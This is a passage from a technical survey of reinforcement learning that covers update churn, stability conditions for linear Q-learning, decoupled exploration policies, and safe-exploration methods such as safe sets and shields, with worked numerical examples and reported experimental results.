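Other work reports better learning with less churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which changes in the values change the policy, which changes the values again and biases later updates. A method that reduces churn in both the values and the policy improved performance across a range of environments and algorithms. Consistent with this, the 2026 Atari agent of Chen, Wang and colleagues learned faster in most games when it averaged more networks.

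The findings are compatible if an agent needs some churn but much less than it has. Schaul and colleagues tested this by giving double DQN a third network, used only for acting, and varying how often it copied the current network. Copying about every 1,000 updates gave most of the exploration benefit, although some games gained from more frequent copies. A method could therefore remove much of the churn before exploration got worse.

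Acting with an old network reduces churn only in the agent's behaviour, so the data become less varied while the learning process stays noisy. Steadying the updates also reduces harmful changes in the targets, and this benefit may outweigh the lost exploration. The balance should depend on the task and on the agent's other sources of exploration.

A direct test would reduce churn in the learner, restore a chosen amount of variation in a separate acting network, and record state coverage as well as return. Schaul and colleagues recommend this separate, adjustable exploration because adjusting the learning rate, batch size or network currently changes churn too.

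### Data that keep linear Q-learning bounded

An agent's choice of actions can also prevent divergence. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that linear Q-learning keeps its weights bounded, with no target network or penalty, if the agent collects data with a suitable policy. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) calls this "optimistic" training, which here means only that the policy stays close to the greedy one. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the probability of action a in state s is

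ε/|A| + (1 − ε) exp(κQ_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(κQ_w(s, b)), with κ = κ₀/max(1, ‖w‖)

Here |A| is the number of actions and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A higher κ makes the policy greedier.

In the linear case, doubling all the weights doubles every Q-value. If the weight vector's length is above 1, doubling it also halves κ, so κQ_w stays the same and the policy depends only on the direction of the weights. Suppose two actions have estimates of w and 2w, and κ₀ is 5. Leaving ε aside, the agent picks the second action 99.3% of the time both at w = 1 and at w = 1,000. If κ were fixed at 5, the agent would almost always pick that action once w reached 10.

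Q-learning stays bounded partly because the data are nearly on-policy. Likewise, the two-state example converges as long as state 1 receives less than a third of the updates.

When the two highest estimates are close, a softmax policy still often picks the second-best action, but this gives up little estimated value. The softmax part of the policy picks actions whose estimates are, on average, at most ln|A|/κ below the maximum. For large weights, this bound is ‖w‖ ln|A|/κ₀, or about 1.4% of ‖w‖ with four actions and κ₀ = 100.

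The policy also has to change smoothly. Under an epsilon-greedy policy, a tiny change in the weights can switch the greedy action and abruptly change the data. The resulting jump in the average update can be as large as the weights. The adaptive κ limits these jumps by making the policy less sensitive to a weight change of a given size when the weights are large.

Together, these properties give a bound on the average update h(w). With a small enough ε and a large enough κ₀, there are positive constants β and C such that

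wᵀh(w) ≤ −β‖w‖² + C‖w‖

The first term pulls the weights towards zero, and the second accounts for the push from the rewards. If β = 0.1 and C = 5, the pull is stronger than the push whenever ‖w‖ exceeds 50. Stability under the theorem therefore depends on limiting exploration, so an agent that needs many random actions to find any reward may not meet the theorem's conditions.

Liu and colleagues tested unmodified Q-learning on a seven-state version of Baird's problem, using ε = 0.1 and κ₀ = 100. The weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps. This is a mild test because every action in their version leads to the seventh state, so the agent collects nearly all its data there under any policy.

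### Bounded weights can still be wrong

*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) extends the guarantee of bounded weights from the average over runs to individual runs. The difference matters because the average can stay bounded while single runs have ever larger spikes. In the paper's example, a spike of size n^¼ occurs at step n with probability 1/n. A spike at step 10,000 has size 10 but adds only 0.001 to the average, and one at step 100 million has size 100 but adds only a millionth. These growing spikes keep occurring forever, so almost every run is unbounded.

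Linear Q-learning avoids this because one update can change the weights only in proportion to the step size and their current length. With suitable step sizes, the weights converge to a bounded region with probability 1. The paper also gives the rate of convergence and bounds the probability of large deviations. These are stronger stability results, but the weights still converge to a region, not to the correct solution.

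*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) shows that Q-learning can diverge even with a single weight, w, when the training policy doesn't depend on the estimates. The greedy policy in the target changes when w crosses zero, so the average update can have a different slope on each side. Suppose the average update is −1 − 0.1|w|. It is negative everywhere, so w falls without limit and there is no fixed point. If the average update is 1 − 0.1|w|, there are fixed points at −10 and 10, but a learner that starts below −10 still diverges. In each of the paper's one-weight examples, learning was stable when the training policy adapted to the estimates.

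With two weights, Q-learning's equation can have more than one solution even under the adaptive policy. Mehta and Meyn construct a problem whose features can represent the true Q-function exactly, and show that the equation has two solutions when ε is small and κ₀ is large. They started ten runs from the same weights with ε = 0.001 and κ₀ = 20. Nine approached one solution and the tenth approached the other. At most one solution can be the true Q-function, so a run can converge to a wrong solution even when the features can represent the right one. The squared Bellman error, which the residual gradient minimises, also had two local minima in one of their examples.

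### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states can help an agent explore more widely, but it can also destabilise its Q-values. A common bonus for state s is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits so far. It is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10, ten times a single goal reward of 1. As the bonuses fade, the Q-values the agent is trying to learn keep changing.

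In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) therefore train two policies. The exploration policy collects the data and learns from the environment's reward plus the bonus. The exploitation policy learns from the same data but receives only the environment's reward, so the bonus never enters its targets. Optimistic actor-critic similarly separates the values it learns from the actions it tries.

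The experiments used two kinds of task. In DeepSea, the agent descends a grid one row at a time and has to go right at every step to reach a reward of 1. With 24 rows, random moves succeed about once in 17 million episodes. In Hallway, the agent walks right to a goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it, then another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. Moving right or staying in place carries a penalty of 0.01 per step, and moving left has no penalty.

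The table gives the return averaged over all of training, so slow learning lowers the score. A2C and PPO are on-policy actor-critic methods. The best possible return is 0.99 in DeepSea and about 1.8 and 2.6 in the two hallways, which continue past the goal.

| Agent | DeepSea, 14 rows | DeepSea, 24 rows | Hallway, goal at 10 | Hallway, goal at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
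| A2C with bonus | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Decoupled A2C | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Decoupled PPO | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoupled DQN | 0.95 | 0.53 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Decoupling helped most in some of the harder tasks, where decoupled agents reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agent. The advantage was not consistent. In DeepSea with 20 rows, the best decoupled agent averaged 0.42, compared with 0.74 for A2C, when both used the bonus.

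Decoupling also made agents less sensitive to the bonus weight in DeepSea. With ten rows, decoupled A2C and DQN came close to the best return for almost every weight between 0.01 and 100. All agents remained sensitive to the weight in Hallway, where searching further takes the agent away from the goal.

The drawback of decoupling is that the exploitation policy learns off-policy. Decoupled DQN scored below zero in Hallway, although an agent that always moved left would score zero. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the unstable results to the difference between the exploration and exploitation policies.

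The actor-critic versions use importance weights to correct for the difference between the exploration and exploitation policies, but these weights can be unstable. If the exploitation policy would take an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, that action's update is multiplied by 90. Some drops in return coincided with unstable weights, and clipping the weights gave similar results.

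Schäfer and colleagues also trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone. In DeepSea, the exploitation policy still solved the task, although the exploration policy never earned high returns. In Hallway, the greater difference between the policies appeared to harm learning. A penalty that kept the two policies close reduced the variation in returns in both tasks. But the closer the policies are, the less the exploration policy can try actions that the exploitation policy wouldn't take.

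### When doing nothing scores best

In many real settings, some exploratory actions can damage equipment or injure people. Penalising harm discourages these actions, but it can also teach the agent to avoid the whole activity.

Suppose an agent can wait, which earns 0, or cross a narrow bridge for a reward of 10. At first it falls in 20% of its attempts, and with practice it would fall in only 2%. The penalty for each fall is 50.

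| Behaviour | Average result per episode | Falls per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing without practice | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 | 20 |
| Crossing after practice | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8 | 2 |

An agent that correctly estimates the value of its current attempts at crossing stops trying, so it never becomes good enough for crossing to be worthwhile. It has no falls, its estimates are accurate and its policy is stable, but more training doesn't help unless it keeps practising.

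The Hallway experiments contain a real case of this kind, with a penalty for movement instead of harm. PPO without a bonus had an average return of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00 in all six versions of the task. Every step to the right and every pause carries a penalty of 0.01, so the agent must have pressed against the left wall almost all the time. When the goal is ten cells away, the best policy takes 20 penalised steps and still has a return of about 1.8. The agent likely failed to learn this because random movement rarely reaches the goal, so at first it learns only that moving right is penalised.

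Even agents that found the goal often stepped back and forth between it and the cell on its left, which halves the penalties but gives up the reward for staying. With the goal at ten, this earns 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85, exactly the average of A2C with the bonus.

A constraint limits how often harm may occur instead of setting a penalty for it. With a limit of 1 fall per 100 episodes, the unpractised agent may try the bridge in only 5% of episodes, and a limit of zero forbids crossing. Many programs enforce the limit by raising a penalty when falls exceed it and lowering the penalty when falls are below it. Lowering the penalty can prompt an inactive agent to act again. If the agent estimates rewards and falls separately, crossing is worth 8 − 0.2 × penalty, so the agent starts crossing again when the penalty drops below 40. It then falls more often while it practises.

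### Learning inside a known safe set

Penalties and constraints reduce harm but usually allow some during training. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) aims to prevent all harm by collecting data only with a policy that stays within a known set of safe states. Someone has to provide this policy, either by writing a controller or training a network to imitate recordings that contain no unsafe states. The policy doesn't have to perform well, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find a better one.

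The data then contain no warning about unsafe states, so Q-learning can overestimate unsafe actions, as it does other actions missing from its data. The method therefore weights the actions in the target by how often the safe policy takes them:

r + γλ ln Σ_b π(b | s′) exp(Q(s′, b)/λ)

Here π is the safe policy with a small probability added for every action. This addition affects only the calculation, not the agent's behaviour during training. The setting λ determines how closely the learner follows the safe policy.

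Suppose a safe action has an estimate of 1, an untried action has an estimate of 3, and π gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Ordinary Q-learning would use 3 as the value of the next state. The formula gives 1.28 for λ = 1 and 2.70 for λ = 0.1. The learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π(b | s′) exp(Q(s′, b)/λ). With λ = 1 it would still pick the untried action 28% of the time, so safe training doesn't ensure that the finished policy is safe.

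Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes, and on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data, and both outperformed the policy that had collected the data. The estimates for unsafe actions stayed at their initial value of zero, which is harmless in the standard game because falling into a hole earns zero.

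The same zeros could be dangerous in another task. Suppose every step gave a reward of −1 and the best safe route from some state were worth −5. With the probabilities above and λ = 1, the learned policy would choose an untried action 89% of the time if its estimate were zero. Raising λ to 10 would reduce this to 8%, but would also keep the policy close to the one that collected the data.

With discrete actions on CartPole, the method reached the maximum return of 500, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. Its estimates also closely matched the observed returns. With continuous actions and a safe policy learned from recordings, it kept the pole nearly upright but earned low returns. Lim and colleagues call this overly conservative and attribute it to imperfect imitation of the recorded policy. Conservative Q-learning also kept pole angles small but earned poor returns in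 several settings.

These tasks are small and have well-known solutions, so a safe controller is easy to obtain. In a harder problem, finding one may take most of the effort. The agent can improve on the controller only by choosing better among the actions the controller sometimes takes. It also can't find out whether a forbidden state is safe.

### Growing the safe set or overriding the agent

A less restrictive approach starts from a small safe set and enlarges it using measurements. This requires an assumption about how quickly danger can increase. Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees, it is on a slope of 15 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 4 degrees per metre. Everywhere within 2.5 metres is then safe. If the rover drives 2 metres and measures 19 degrees, it can safely go another 1.5 metres.

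The rover must also be able to get back, since it could get stuck in a safe spot with no safe way out. If the slope can change twice as fast as assumed, the rover may drive onto ground that is too steep, and if the assumption is too cautious, it may stop early. The rover can never explore a flat valley behind a steep ridge, however long it measures.

A shield lets the learner explore but replaces any proposed action that fails a safety check. A recovery policy takes control when the danger becomes too great and steers the agent back to safety. Lim and colleagues mention earlier systems that filter or override unsafe actions using model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model. Other systems estimate danger with a safety critic, which has to be trained on examples of unsafe transitions. Those examples can come from a simulator or past accidents; otherwise, the agent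 has to cause some harm itself.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it can never discover |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or fixed constraint | A way to measure harm and a suitable price or limit | Skills that pay only after more failures than the agent will accept |
| Fixed safe set | A varied policy that stays inside it | Anything outside, including safe alternatives |
| Growing safe set | A safe start and a limit on how fast danger increases | Safe areas that it can reach only through danger |
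| Shield or recovery policy | A model or examples of harm, and a reliable way back | Safe actions that the check always rejects |

False alarms can be permanent for the same reason that pessimistic estimates can. If a shield rejects every action with an estimated risk above 5%, and a harmless action's risk is estimated at 10%, the agent never takes that action and so never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

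The learner's updates also have to account for the shield. Suppose the best permitted action in the next state has an estimated value of 1, and an action that the shield always blocks has an estimated value of 3. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, ordinary Q-learning sets the target at 2.7, although the agent can never take the blocked action. Taking the maximum over only the permitted actions gives 0.9. The program must also store the action that the agent carried out. If it stores the rejected proposal, the dangerous action gets credit for the results of the safe replacement, and the agent would choose the dangerous action if the shield were later removed.
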